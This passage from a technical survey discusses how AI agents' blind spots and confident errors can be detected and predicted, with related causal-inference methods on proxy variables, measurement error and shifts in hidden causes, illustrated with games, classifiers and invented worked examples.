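With a strict oracle, switching from random states to any natural form of teaching cut the score by more than half. The main problem was which states the feedback covered, rather than the forest's ability to generalise, since scores on the covered states were almost as low, at 0.48 to 0.49. A good player avoids bad fruit, so its demonstrations contain hardly any states near one. The agent learned in a world of good fruit and moves towards everything that falls, so it will visit the states near bad fruit that the demonstrations lack.

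Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020), in *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*, found another cause in how the labels are combined. On the left half of the screen, where all fruit is good, the agent and a perfect demonstrator always agree. In the safe parts of the right half, they sometimes disagree harmlessly. The Dawid-Skene algorithm, which combines the labels, separated states with no disagreements from all the others, so it grouped harmless disagreements with dangerous ones.

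A less skilful demonstrator, who picked any acceptable action at random, disagreed with the agent everywhere. Disagreement was more frequent in the dangerous states, which made them easier to identify, and the algorithm's accuracy rose from 48 to 93 percent. But the agent's average reward fell from 45 to −10 when it used the resulting classifier. The algorithm had underestimated how common blind spots were, so the cutoff was too high, and the agent asked for help in 15 percent of states instead of 29 percent. Performance improved when the agent spent a third of its budget on perfect demonstrations, to estimate how common blind spots were, and the rest on imperfect ones.

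The second game, a version of FlappyBird, shows the same gap between a good map and good behaviour. The agent steers a bird between pipes and learns in the simulator to fly high on the approach. In the "real" version, copper pipes near the ground cause a dangerous wind, so the bird should approach them low. But the agent can't observe what a pipe is made of. Whenever the classifier flags a state, the agent asks the oracle for an action and takes it.

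| Policy | Reward, strict oracle | States queried | Reward, lenient oracle | States queried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | 13 | 100% | 13 | 100% |
| Never ask | −319 | 0% | −316 | 0% |
| Corrections | −147 | 21% | −125 | 14% |
| Demonstrations | −198 | 20% | −186 | 23% |
| Reviewed demonstrations | −151 | 25% | −373 | 5% |

With a lenient oracle, learning from corrections closed 58 percent of the performance gap between never asking and always asking, while the agent asked in only 14 percent of states. Learning from reviewed demonstrations made the agent perform worse than never asking, even though the review had removed false labels. At the start of an approach, the oracle flies low and the agent would fly high, but flying high is still acceptable at that point, so the review marked these states as safe. The agent then flew high without asking and reached states that no demonstration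 had covered, where the classifier gave no warning. Without the review, false alarms at the start made the agent ask for help, and the oracle's answers kept it near the demonstrated path.

Corrections also leave a gap, because the oracle steers the agent away before it reaches the most dangerous states. An agent that later starts near one of those states has no labels to guide it. In 2020, Ramakrishnan and colleagues reduced this problem by estimating how the world changes after each action and passing every "unacceptable" label a few steps forward, to states the agent would probably have reached. In Catcher, the agent then did about as well as one that had collected its labels by running into danger uncorrected. Adding corrections to a fixed set of demonstrations also raised the reward in both games. No people took part in these tests, and the researchers warn that human corrections would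 arrive late, so the agent might attribute them to the wrong action.

### The games had the correlation built in

In Catcher, bad fruit falls only on the right half of the screen and the agent observes where the fruit is, so the designers gave the agent a proxy feature that marks the boundary of the failure region exactly. In FlappyBird, the hazard comes from copper pipes close to the ground, and the agent observes how high the pipes are. A score of 0.994 therefore shows that the procedure can learn the boundary of a failure region if an observed feature marks it and the labels cover all the states evenly. It isn't evidence that ambulances, or any other hidden cause outside a game, have such a proxy.

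Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019) say in *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* that performance depends on how strongly the available features correlate with the regions where errors occur. If the agent has a noisy feature that detects 30 percent of ambulances, it can learn to hand control to a human in those cases. It would need a better feature to do so for the other 70 percent. In their experiments, they varied the share of blind spots, the amount of demonstration data and the human's error rate, but not the strength of this correlation.

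The problem in that work is also easier than the original one, because the relevant variable is available to the agent. The driving agent has features for nearby ambulances but has learned to ignore them, because its simulator contained no ambulances. The task is to find out which of many ignored features matter. Looking for anything new doesn't work. In one test, the trees were green in the simulator and red in the real world. A classifier given every feature associated red trees with blind spots, and since every real state had red trees, it always handed control to the human.

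Ramakrishnan and colleagues solved this by first predicting the human's actions from the features. They kept a feature only if it improved the prediction beyond what the agent's own features allowed, as the presence of an ambulance would for a human driver but the colour of trees would not. When the human and agent disagreed, they counted it as an agent error if one of these neglected features was present, and as a human error otherwise. With enough demonstrations, the system did about as well as an ideal policy for sharing control.

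### Searching for confident errors

Related work starts with classifiers already in use. An *unknown unknown* is an error that a classifier makes with high confidence, so its confidence score can't be used to flag it. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to search for these errors with a limited number of questions to an oracle. The paper's main example is a classifier trained only on black dogs and white or brown cats. It learns to classify by colour and confidently labels a white dog as a cat.

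Lakkaraju and colleagues assume that errors caused by biased training data cluster in certain parts of the feature space, and that the available features can characterise them. Without such features, they write, no learning algorithm could do better than blind search. These assumptions are close to the one about driving agents. But the nose and whiskers that would identify a white dog are in the picture, and only the training data kept the classifier from using them.

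The search begins by sorting the confidently classified inputs into groups that have similar features and similar confidence scores, each with a short description. It then treats the groups as a *multi-armed bandit*, a problem named after slot machines with unknown payouts. Each confirmed error earns 1 point, minus a charge for the oracle's time. After one try in every group, the algorithm always samples next from the group with the highest value of

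ū_i + √(2 ln N / N_i)

Here ū_i is the average payout of group i so far, N_i is the number of samples from it, and N is the total for all groups. The second term is large for groups with few samples, so the algorithm keeps exploring. Each question removes an input from its group, which changes the share of errors among those left. The averages and counts therefore give less weight to older results.

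On a set of cat and dog pictures, the algorithm soon began choosing fewer pictures from a group of white cats, which the classifier handled well, and kept choosing white chihuahuas and brown dogs. It beat random search, a search of the least confident predictions, and two searches for the inputs least like the training data.

In three of the four datasets, Lakkaraju and colleagues created the bias themselves by removing certain kinds of examples from the training data. The fourth is better evidence that errors cluster naturally, because they added no bias and simply applied a classifier trained on reviews of electronics to reviews of books. In all four datasets, the errors were more concentrated in the groups than in random groups of the same sizes, with an entropy (a measure of how evenly they were spread) about 32 to 37 percent lower.

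Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, object to counting every error as equally valuable. Once the bandit algorithm has found a rich group, it earns the most by staying there. In their test with cat and dog pictures, the first five errors found by an optimal bandit policy were mostly similar tabby cats near a cage. Someone who wants to know where a classifier fails learns little from the fifth such picture. Bansal and Weld instead score a set of discovered errors S by how well it covers all the inputs x:

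U(S) = Σ_x c(x) · max_{q ∈ S} sim(x, q)

Here c(x) is the classifier's confidence, and sim(x, q) is the similarity between an input and a discovered error. Similarity falls from 1 towards 0 with distance. Suppose two failure regions contain 100 inputs each, the classifier is fully confident on all of them, and similarity is 0.8 between any two inputs in the same region and 0 across regions. The first error found in each region adds 80.2 to the score, while a second one in the same region adds only 0.2.

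Bansal and Weld's search repeatedly picks the input with the highest expected gain in coverage. It scored 24 to 46 percent higher than the bandit algorithm on four datasets, and reached 48 to 74 percent of the score of a search that was given the locations of all the errors in advance. The bandit algorithm's lower score is expected, since it was built to maximise something else. Coverage still matters for failure prediction, because a predictor trained on fifty examples from one region has no examples from the others. The coverage measure still depends on the assumption that errors cluster, since it treats each discovered error as informative about its neighbours.

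Both searches can only find errors in a fixed collection of inputs. Vandenhof and Law (2019), in *Contradict the Machine*, asked paid online workers to write new inputs. Their method describes the classifier's confident predictions with simple rules, for example that a film review is positive if it contains "best" and doesn't contain "bad". A worker then rewrites a positive review so that it becomes negative but still fits the rule. On three text datasets, the method scored 32 to 68 percent higher than the bandit algorithm of Lakkaraju and colleagues, where the score is errors found minus the cost of the workers' actions. Most of the gain came from the workers and the rules. Choosing the next rule at random worked about as well as choosing it with a bandit algorithm.

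### Inferring which feature is missing

A map of blind spots shows where an agent fails but not which variable it lacks. Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors*, infer the missing variable from behaviour. An observer who sees every relevant feature and knows the best policy watches an actor, which may be a program or a person. The observer considers each possible list b of features the actor can't perceive, together with each possible rate η of random mistakes. Given the recorded actions D, the probability of each combination is

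P(b, η | D) ∝ P(b) · P(η) · Π_i Σ_s P(s | o_i) · π*(a_i | s, η)

Here o_i is the i-th situation with the features in b hidden, and s is a full situation the actor might assume it is in. The last factor is the probability that the actor takes action a_i if it follows the best policy for s, apart from random mistakes at rate η. If an actor keeps walking up to red objects it should avoid, as if they were green, colour-blindness explains this much better than a long series of accidents.

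In a simulated grid with one red or green object, the actor couldn't perceive colour and made random moves 10 percent of the time. After 100 observations, the method assigned 70 percent probability to the correct answer, that only colour was missing, but its most likely estimate for the rate of random moves was 40 percent. Estimating the rate still helped. When Ramakrishnan and colleagues fixed it at 1 percent and the actor moved randomly more often than that, the method wrongly attributed the extra mistakes to other missing features.

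They then tested people in a mock kitchen. Participants prepared dishes from memory, and nothing in the kitchen distinguished the salt from the sugar. About 24 percent of all actions were errors, 7 percent because of the salt and sugar and 17 percent for other reasons, such as forgetting an ingredient. The method identified exactly the two confusing locations about 30 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent for random guessing.

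Whether the kitchen needs a label on the jar or the cooks need reminders depends on this distinction, but the data may not be enough to make it. Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that the same record can result from a blind spot with little noise or from a lot of noise with no blind spot. The method also requires an observer whose list of candidate features already includes the missing one. A kitchen designer could use it to learn that people confuse salt and sugar, but not to discover a cause that nobody has thought to record.

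### The same problems in language models

The methods described so far date from 2017 to 2021, and researchers tested them on small games, simple text classifiers and pictures of pets. Work from 2026 deals with similar problems in language models, where confident errors are still common. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026) examines systems that look up documents before they answer. A common way to detect their errors is to ask the same question several times and check whether the answers differ. With five answers per question, 42 percent of the wrong answers from one type of system and 59 percent from another came with no disagreement. Even with 20 answers per question, 68 percent of the errors on one dataset still showed none. Methods that only compare the answers can't find these errors, so *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* turns to signals from the retrieved evidence and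 the retrieval process.

A language model can also fail on a prompt only occasionally. If it gives a harmful answer 2 percent of the time, five attempts will miss the problem in 90 percent of cases, and 150 attempts will miss it in 5 percent. Testing every prompt 150 times takes a lot of compute, so *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) tests whether information about prompts that passed a short test can predict which will fail a longer one. The tester ranks these prompts and uses the remaining tests on the highest-ranked. The paper compares this method with choosing prompts at random. This is again a failure predictor built on observed features, but part of what it has to predict is the randomness of the model's own answers.

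Another model can do the search itself. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), a language model looks for behaviours of a second model, such as habits in how it hedges its answers or draws cats. A search that tries many candidate patterns will find some by chance, so the method limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of reported findings that are wrong. However, a baseline that limited only the error of individual tests covered the most behaviours, because it could report findings more freely.

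## What makes an observed feature a valid proxy

A feature only has to be correlated with failures to forecast them in one fixed setting. In the ambulance example, the failure rates with and without a large vehicle are useful whatever causes the correlation, as long as the streets stay the same.

Questions about causes demand more. Suppose that heart disease is more common among night workers than among day workers. Night work may cause it, or more night workers may smoke. Write A for the factor whose effect is in question, Y for the outcome and U, as before, for the hidden cause. The data give the rate

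P(y | a) = Σ_u P(y | a, u) · P(u | a)

but the rate that would result if everybody worked nights is

P(y | do(a)) = Σ_u P(y | a, u) · P(u)

where do(a) means setting A to the value a for everyone. The first sum weights smokers by their share among night workers, the second by their share in the whole population. Statisticians call a variable that affects both A and Y, as smoking does here, a *confounder*. Correcting for it means getting from the first sum to the second, and a proxy can help with that only if it meets conditions that correlation does not guarantee. Similar conditions apply when a failure predictor moves to a place where the hidden cause is more common.

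### The bias from leaving a variable out

Take an invented case in which each year of education adds $500 to annual pay and each point of ability, on some scale, adds $1,000. A survey records pay and education but not ability, and each extra year of education goes with 0.4 points more ability on average. A straight line fitted to pay and education then rises by 500 + 1,000 × 0.4 = $900 per year. The lecture notes *Specification Error* give the general formula for this *omitted-variable bias*:

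b = β_A + β_U · Cov(A, U) / Var(A)

Here b is the slope observed in the data, β_A is the true effect of A (education), and β_U is the effect of the hidden variable. The bias is zero only if the hidden variable has no effect or is uncorrelated with A. More data does not reduce the bias.

$900 is the right figure for forecasting pay in this population, because people with another year of education earn that much more on average. But it is nearly double what someone deciding whether to study another year should expect to gain from it.

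### When a proxy can replace the hidden variable

Many researchers would add a test score to the regression in place of ability. Lejeune, in *Regression analysis with cross-sectional data*, restates two conditions from Wooldridge's econometrics textbook under which this removes the bias. They can be called redundancy and absorption:

- *Redundancy*: once ability is known, the score adds nothing to the prediction of pay.
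- *Absorption*: among people with the same score, ability is unrelated to education.

The value of a worker's car may well reflect ability, but it violates redundancy because higher pay also lets workers afford better cars. Workers with equally valuable cars tend to have similar pay for that reason alone. Suppose that ability is unrelated to education, so omitting it wouldn't bias the estimated effect of education, and that car value equals pay plus random noise. If the noise varies as much as the part of pay that education doesn't explain, controlling for car value cuts the estimated effect of education from $500 to $250.

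Absorption is harder to satisfy. Suppose a test measures ability without noise, but each year of schooling also adds 0.7 points to the score. Of two people with the same score, the one with an extra year of schooling has 0.7 points less ability. The regression then estimates the effect of a year of schooling as 500 − 1,000 × 0.7 = −$200, as if education lowered pay.

Ordinary noise also violates absorption. If a score is ability plus random error, then among people with equal scores, the better educated are still somewhat abler on average, and more of them scored below their ability. The exception is *Berkson error*, in which the true value varies randomly around the recorded one. For example, if a researcher assigns each field the average ozone level of its district, and the fields deviate from that average at random, the other coefficients in a linear regression stay unbiased.

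### Is a poor proxy better than none?

In the 1970s, econometricians argued over whether to include a poor proxy or omit it. McCallum (1972), in *Relative Asymptotic Bias from Errors of Omission and Measurement*, and Wickens (1972), in *A Note on the Use of Proxy Variables*, both concluded that including the proxy, however poor, always gives less bias. Aigner (1974), in *MSE dominance of least squares with errors-of-observation*, objected that a proxy can also make an estimate more variable. Counting both bias and variance, he found that including the proxy was not always better, but he still recommended it in a broad range of cases. Frost (1979) returned to the problem in *Proxy variables and specification bias*.

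The answer depends on why the proxy is imperfect. Kluger, Lobell and Owen (2023), in *Biases in estimates of air pollution impacts*, compare the two biases directly. If there is one hidden variable, and the proxy is related to the other features only through it, including the proxy never makes the bias worse. With a single other feature, their result implies that the share of the bias left after including the proxy is

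(1 − r²) / (1 − r²s²)

where r is the correlation between the proxy and the hidden variable, and s is the correlation between the hidden variable and A. If r = 0.7 and s = 0.5, 58 percent of the bias remains, and the estimated effect of education falls only from $900 to about $730. Even with r = 0.9, 24 percent remains.

If the proxy has its own link to A, including it can produce a larger error than leaving the variable out. Using the test that schooling improves gave an error of $700, compared with $400 using no test. Kluger and colleagues call a similar example of theirs rather artificial. They also found that proxies with purely random errors can increase bias when two hidden variables have opposite effects. Omitting both variables produces biases of 0.2 and −0.2, which cancel out. Including noisy proxies removes unequal parts of the two biases, leaving a total of about 0.026. They still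 expect that including a noisy proxy will reduce bias more often than not.

*A general condition for bias attenuation by a nondifferentially mismeasured confounder* (Zhang and Lee, 2024) proves a comparable result for nonlinear relationships. Adjusting for the proxy cannot increase the bias if the hidden variable's effects on A and on the outcome each keep the same direction throughout, the proxy depends only on the hidden variable, and higher values of the proxy go with higher values of the hidden variable.

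Using several proxies reduces the bias further without removing it. *On the Robustness of Coefficient Estimates to the Inclusion of Proxy Variables* (Bollinger and Minier, 2015) reports simulations with a true effect of 1 and three noisy proxies for a confounder. When the confounder had a correlation of 0.5 with the factor being studied, the estimate averaged 1.05 with all three proxies and up to 1.29 with fewer. At a correlation of 0.9, it averaged 1.26 even with all three. When the true effect was zero, the estimates still averaged between 0.05 and 0.29, so a researcher could easily conclude that a factor with no effect matters. *Bounding the Effects of Proxy Variables on Regression Coefficients* (Pratt and Krasker, 1986) shows that a researcher who can state a minimum correlation between the proxy and the hidden variable can calculate a range in which the true coefficients must lie.

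### Correcting for known measurement error

Random error in an outcome makes estimates less precise but does not bias them, as Lejeune explains. Random error in an explanatory variable shrinks that variable's own coefficient towards zero, and, as with education, it can push the coefficients of other variables away from zero. Removing the bias requires knowing how the errors arise, and above all whether they depend on the outcome. Error is *non-differential* if the proxy depends only on the hidden cause:

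P(w | a, y, u) = P(w | u)

The night-work question can illustrate this with invented figures. Of 5,000 night workers, 3,000 smoke, and of 5,000 day workers, 1,000 do. Heart disease affects 20 percent of smokers and 5 percent of non-smokers, whatever their shift. The rate is therefore 14 percent among night workers and 8 percent among day workers, although night work has no effect. Nobody has recorded who smokes, but a medical examination has recorded yellow fingers:

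| | Smoker | Non-smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow fingers | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| No yellow fingers | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Comparing only workers with the same finger colour, and then averaging over the colours in the whole population, reduces the false effect from 6 percentage points to 3.3. Pearl (2012), in *On Measurement Bias in Causal Inference*, describes how to remove the rest, using an idea he adapts from Greenland and Lash. The table is a 2-by-2 matrix that turns numbers of smokers and non-smokers into numbers of workers with and without yellow fingers. Among the night workers with heart disease are 600 smokers and 100 non-smokers, so 0.8 × 600 + 0.1 × 100 = 490 have yellow fingers and 210 don't. Inverting the matrix recovers the original numbers. If a share ε of smokers lack yellow fingers and a share δ of non-smokers have them, then

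smokers = [(1 − δ) · yellow − δ · not yellow] / (1 − ε − δ)

For the patients, this gives (0.9 × 490 − 0.1 × 210) / 0.7 = 600. The calculation doesn't identify which individuals smoke, but repeating it for every group gives the disease rates of smokers and non-smokers on each shift, and the false effect disappears.

The matrix has no inverse when ε + δ = 1, because the formula then divides by zero. This happens when yellow fingers are equally common among smokers and non-smokers, which makes the two columns of the table identical. Near that point the inverse exists but is of little use, because it magnifies small recording errors. Wrongly recording ten workers as having yellow fingers adds 14 to the estimated number of smokers when the divisor is 0.7. If 35 percent of smokers and 30 percent of non-smokers had yellow fingers, the divisor would be 0.05 and the same mistake would add 200.

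Wrong error rates bias the result, but sometimes the bias is easy to notice because the result is impossible. A researcher who believed that only 60 percent of smokers have yellow fingers would calculate that 840 patients smoke, although there are only 700 patients.

The calculation also assumes that the disease doesn't affect the fingers. If many patients stop smoking after diagnosis, so that only 60 percent of those who smoked still have yellow fingers, the error becomes *differential*, meaning that it depends on the outcome. Using the original table for everyone would then put the disease rate among night workers at about 15 percent for smokers and 12.5 percent for non-smokers, when the true rates are 20 and 5 percent. Pearl's solution is to use a separate matrix for each combination of A and Y, which requires error rates for healthy and sick workers on both shifts.

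### Why two proxies can do what one cannot

Researchers rarely know a proxy's error rates. With only one proxy, they can't tell whether the data came from an accurate proxy and a real effect of night work, or from a noisy proxy and no effect. *Measurement bias and effect restoration in causal inference* (Kuroki and Pearl, 2014) showed that researchers can sometimes use a second proxy to estimate the error rates without an outside study. *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder* (Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2016) found that the error rates aren't needed.

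Let W be yellow fingers and Z, the second proxy, be carrying a lighter. In the same invented population, 70 percent of smokers and 20 percent of non-smokers carry one. The researcher observes:

| Group | Yellow fingers | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|
| Night workers with a lighter | 68.8% | 17.6% |
| Night workers without a lighter | 35.2% | 10.4% |
| Day workers with a lighter | 42.7% | 12.0% |
| Day workers without a lighter | 16.0% | 6.3% |

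Lighters don't cause heart disease, so if night workers with lighters have more of it than those without, it is because more of them smoke. The share with yellow fingers tracks that difference. Among night workers, those with lighters have a 33.6 percentage point higher rate of yellow fingers and a 7.2 percentage point higher rate of disease. A straight line through these two groups, relating disease to yellow fingers, gives a disease rate of 11 percent when 38 percent have yellow fingers, as in the whole population. The line through the two groups of day workers gives the same rate, so night work has no effect on disease. This calculation used neither smoking records nor the proxy's error rates.

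The lines in this example correspond to a *bridge function*, h(w, a). It assigns a number to each value of W so that the averages match the outcome in every group defined by Z:

E[Y | z, a] = Σ_w h(w, a) · P(w | z, a)

Here h is 24.3 percent for yellow fingers and 2.9 percent for other fingers, on both shifts. These values are further apart than the actual disease rates of workers with and without yellow fingers because they correct for yellow fingers being an imperfect sign of smoking. Averaging h over smokers, 80 percent of whom have yellow fingers, gives their disease rate of 20 percent, and averaging it over non-smokers gives theirs of 5 percent. The values of h aren't probabilities and can be negative. Averaging h over the whole population gives the disease rate that would result from setting A to a.

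For normally distributed variables, two regressions are enough to recover the true effect. Suppose the pay survey includes two ability tests with independent errors, each with a correlation of 0.7 with ability. Regressing pay on education and the first test gives $732 per year of education and $419 per point on the first test. Regressing the second test on education and the first test gives 0.232 points per year of education and 0.419 points per point on the first test. The true effect of a year of education is then 732 − 419 × 0.232 / 0.419 = $500.

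Miao and colleagues require W to be independent of both A and Z given the hidden cause, and Z to be independent of the outcome given the hidden cause and A. They allow Z to be directly linked to A, and W to affect the outcome directly. Kuroki and Pearl's general method does not allow W to affect the outcome directly, because it has to determine the error rates first.

Two proxies can give a seriously misleading estimate if they are connected to the wrong variables. If chemicals used on the night shift gave yellow fingers to an extra 10 percent of smokers and non-smokers there, the method would produce an estimate that night work lowers the rate of heart disease by 2.1 percentage points. *A proxy-based approach for unmeasured confounding in electronic health records research* (2025) notes that applied researchers still make little use of proxy methods.

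### What completeness requires

The method also fails if the proxies carry too little information. In the example, the calculation for night workers divides by 0.336, the difference in the rate of yellow fingers between those with and without lighters. That number is 0.7 × 0.48, where 0.7 is the difference in the rate of yellow fingers between smokers and non-smokers, and 0.48 is the difference in the smoking rate between night workers with and without lighters. If either proxy were unrelated to smoking, the divisor would be zero.

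*Completeness* extends this requirement to hidden causes with more than two values. One of its two parts in Miao and colleagues' work is that, for every function g of the hidden cause and every a,

if E[g(U) | z, a] = 0 for all z, then g(U) = 0

No pattern in the hidden cause may average to zero in every group that Z defines. The other part is a similar requirement on how W reflects Z. For categorical variables, each proxy needs at least as many categories as the hidden cause.

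Suppose there are three kinds of workers: non-smokers, light smokers and heavy smokers. Yellow fingers occur in 10, 45 and 80 percent of them, respectively, and heart disease in 5, 5 and 20 percent. On average, a group of 100 light smokers has 45 people with yellow fingers and 5 with heart disease. A group of 50 non-smokers and 50 heavy smokers also averages 45 people with yellow fingers, but 12.5 with heart disease. Because yellow fingers are equally common in both groups, no bridge function that uses finger colour can give the correct rate of heart disease for both.

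In *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*, Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues (2026) discuss an inspector who gives drones from two factories the same grade although their quality differs. They prove that when the aim is prediction, data from enough sufficiently different settings can make up for a proxy that misses such differences. The problem is harder when the hidden cause varies continuously. In *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024) construct an example in which, for any finite number of settings, some wave-shaped pattern in the hidden cause cannot be detected in any of them but appears in the next.

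A proxy can correlate strongly with the hidden variables on average but barely predict one of their components. *ProximalFM* (2026) measures how much each proxy improves the prediction of each component in simulated data sets. The typical improvement in R² was about 0.28 averaged across components, but about 0.05 for the weakest component.

Miao and colleagues point out that researchers can check completeness in the yes-or-no case just by seeing whether Z and W are correlated among night workers and among day workers. But this check assumes that the hidden cause has only two values, which researchers cannot establish from the data. *Proximal Causal Inference for Time Series from N-of-1Mobile Device Data* (2026) describes completeness in general as untestable.

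Even when completeness holds, a bridge function may not exist, or it may be too unstable to estimate. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) treats these as separate questions. The instability comes from undoing the blurring described earlier for normally distributed variables. If the proxy's correlation with the hidden cause is r, a bridge function has to multiply a component of order k, and any sampling error in it, by 1/rᵏ. For r = 0.5, the factor is 32 at order 5 and 1,024 at order 10.

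### When the outcome is a model's failure

The outcome is now F, the failure of a model. The algebra stays the same, and *Simultaneous Inference for Proximal Causal Learning with Weak Proxies* (2026) sets up its bridge function for yes-or-no events like F. Suppose a company has deployed a new software version mainly on streets near hospitals, and an engineer wants to know whether the new version's higher failure rate is due to the software or to the ambulances there. A is the software version, and U is the presence of an ambulance.

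Some of the conditions are easier to believe here than in medicine. An engineer can list every feature the agent reads. A log of ambulance dispatches that the agent never receives cannot influence its actions, so it is a plausible choice for Z. It would still be invalid if it carried information about some other hidden cause, such as roads closed after an accident. The sensors also record a vehicle's size before the agent acts, so the failure cannot change the reading the way illness changed the smokers' fingers. Differential error can still arise if the company mostly keeps recordings that end in a failure.

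The engineer may not need proxies, because running both versions on the same recorded inputs and comparing their next actions keeps the hidden cause fixed. This doesn't work for longer drives, where each action changes what the agent sees next, or for factors such as the weather.

Redundancy is less plausible because the agent observes the proxy. For example, the agent may slow down for every large vehicle and so fail less often near a large ambulance than near a small one. If so, vehicle size affects failure directly, and Kuroki and Pearl's general method doesn't apply. Miao and colleagues' formula still allows vehicle size as W, but not as Z.

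The roles change if the question is about the agent's own actions, such as whether braking causes failures. The agent chooses its action partly by vehicle size, so size can no longer be W. It could be Z if size has no bearing on whether an action is acceptable once the action and the presence of an ambulance are known. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* treats these alternatives as competing causal hypotheses and warns against switching between them until one gives an attractive answer.

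Completeness is also harder to achieve, because "failure" covers mistakes with many unrelated causes. If the streets near hospitals also have more roadworks and more cyclists that the agent cannot recognise, the proxies must carry separate information about each. Vehicle size and a dispatch log would reveal little about roadworks.

A bridge function may not exist if failure sets in abruptly. For example, a braking agent's probability of skidding might jump from 0 to 100 percent once the road exceeds a certain slipperiness. If the proxy is a slipperiness reading with normally distributed error, any function of the reading, averaged over that error, changes smoothly with the true slipperiness and cannot reproduce the jump. The engineer can only approximate the jump, and closer approximations magnify sampling error more.

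## When the hidden cause becomes more or less common

A failure predictor is trained on data from one place or period and used in another, where the hidden cause may be more or less common. If every proxy link stays the same, this change is called a latent shift, and proxies handle it better than any other kind. The failure rate for a given input still changes, but the observed data often contain enough information to correct the predictions.

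### Ambulances rise from 2 to 10 percent

Suppose that a new hospital opens, and ambulances are now present in 10 percent of states instead of 2 percent. They look the same as before. A large vehicle is visible in 90 percent of states with an ambulance and in 10 percent of the others, and the agent still fails exactly when an ambulance is present. Out of 10,000 states:

| | Large vehicle | No large vehicle | Total |
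|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance: the agent fails | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| No ambulance: the agent is right | 900 | 8,100 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,800 | 8,200 | 10,000 |

The flag still catches 90 percent of the failures. But a flagged state now fails 50 percent of the time, up from 15.5 percent, and an unflagged state fails 1.2 percent of the time, up from 0.23 percent. These changes follow from Bayes' rule, which *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* applies to diagnostic tests. The chance that a positive result is correct changes with the share of the population that is sick, even if the test's error rates stay fixed.

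The odds of an ambulance have risen from 2:98 to 10:90, a factor of 5.44, and the odds of failure rise by the same factor at every input. Multiplying the predictor's odds by 5.44 therefore corrects them. At large vehicles, they go from 180:980 to 1:1. The multiplication doesn't change the order of the odds, so the predictor still ranks the inputs correctly without it.

An agent that ranks states correctly can still make the wrong decision about asking for help if it compares the old failure probabilities with a threshold based on how bad a failure is relative to a request. Before the hospital opened, asking at large vehicles was worthwhile only if a failure was more than 6.4 times as bad as a request. Now it is worthwhile if a failure is more than twice as bad. An agent for which a failure is 4 times as bad was therefore right never to ask before the hospital opened. If it still never asks,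 its loss per 10,000 states, counting each request as 1, is 1,000 × 4 = 4,000. Asking at large vehicles would reduce that loss to 1,800 + 100 × 4 = 2,200.

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured this effect on 30 medical image tasks. They trained neural networks, then resampled the test images to make the most common class up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. The predicted probabilities became less accurate as the imbalance grew, and decision thresholds tuned on the original data stopped working well. The ranking of cases stayed about as accurate, as measured by AUROC (the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one).

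Temperature scaling, a popular repair that divides all of a network's scores by one constant, did not fix the probabilities. Also adding to each class's score a constant fitted using the expected class frequencies kept the error close to zero. (For the ambulance flag, the equivalent is to add ln 5.44, or about 1.7, to every log-odds.) Decisions based on the corrected scores cost 25 percent less on average. Godau and colleagues found that only one of 53 earlier studies using the same data mentioned such a recalibration.

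In these tasks the outcome itself becomes more common, as in the ambulance example, where failures and ambulances coincide. If failures have several causes, even the ranking can change. Suppose low sun makes the agent fail 3 percent of the time at a crossing that ambulances never use. On another street, it fails only because of ambulances, which used to be there 2 percent of the time. After the hospital opens, the street's failure rate rises to 10 percent while the crossing's stays at 3 percent, so the street becomes the more dangerous of the two.

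### Estimating the new frequency without labels

To correct the probabilities, an engineer needs to know how common ambulances have become. Unlabelled recordings are enough for this. The recordings show large vehicles in 18 percent of states, so the correction that recovered the number of smokers from yellow fingers gives the share π of states with an ambulance:

π = (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.08 / 0.80 = 10 percent

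Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a paper from 1978. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, review it and give its variance when the error rates are known:

Var(π) = s(1 − s) / (n · d²)

where s is the share of flagged states, n is the number of recorded states, and d is the divisor, here 0.80. With 1,000 states, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points. Now take a weak proxy that is present in 55 percent of states with an ambulance and 45 percent of the others. The divisor shrinks to 0.10 and the standard error grows to 16 points, which makes an estimate of 10 percent nearly useless. To match the precision of vehicle size, the engineer would need about 108 times as many recordings.

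Uncertainty about the error rates adds to this. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant participants in an East African survey tested positive for HIV, or 5.3 percent. Correcting for the test's errors lowers the estimate to 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, which a validation study had measured on only 32 people without HIV.

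As with the smokers, an impossible result in a large sample, such as a negative frequency, shows that the old error rates no longer apply.

### When the training data do not show the hidden cause

The engineer could learn the proxy link because every failure revealed an ambulance, but in many data sets nothing shows which cases had the hidden cause. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found conditions under which adaptation is still possible. They consider a *source domain*, such as a hospital with complete records, and a *target domain*, such as a hospital where nobody has recorded the outcomes.

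In the source domain, they observe the inputs X, the outcome Y, a proxy W and a *concept* C, an intermediate variable. Within each hidden group, the inputs affect the outcome only through C. In the target domain, they observe only X. In their medical example, X is the raw health record, Y is a diagnosis, and C is a doctor's summary of the presence and spread of an infection. The patient's region is the proxy W for income, the hidden cause U.

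With subscripts s for source and t for target, the predictor for the target is

P_t(y | x) ∝ Σ_u P_s(y | x, u) · P_s(u | x) · P_t(u) / P_s(u)

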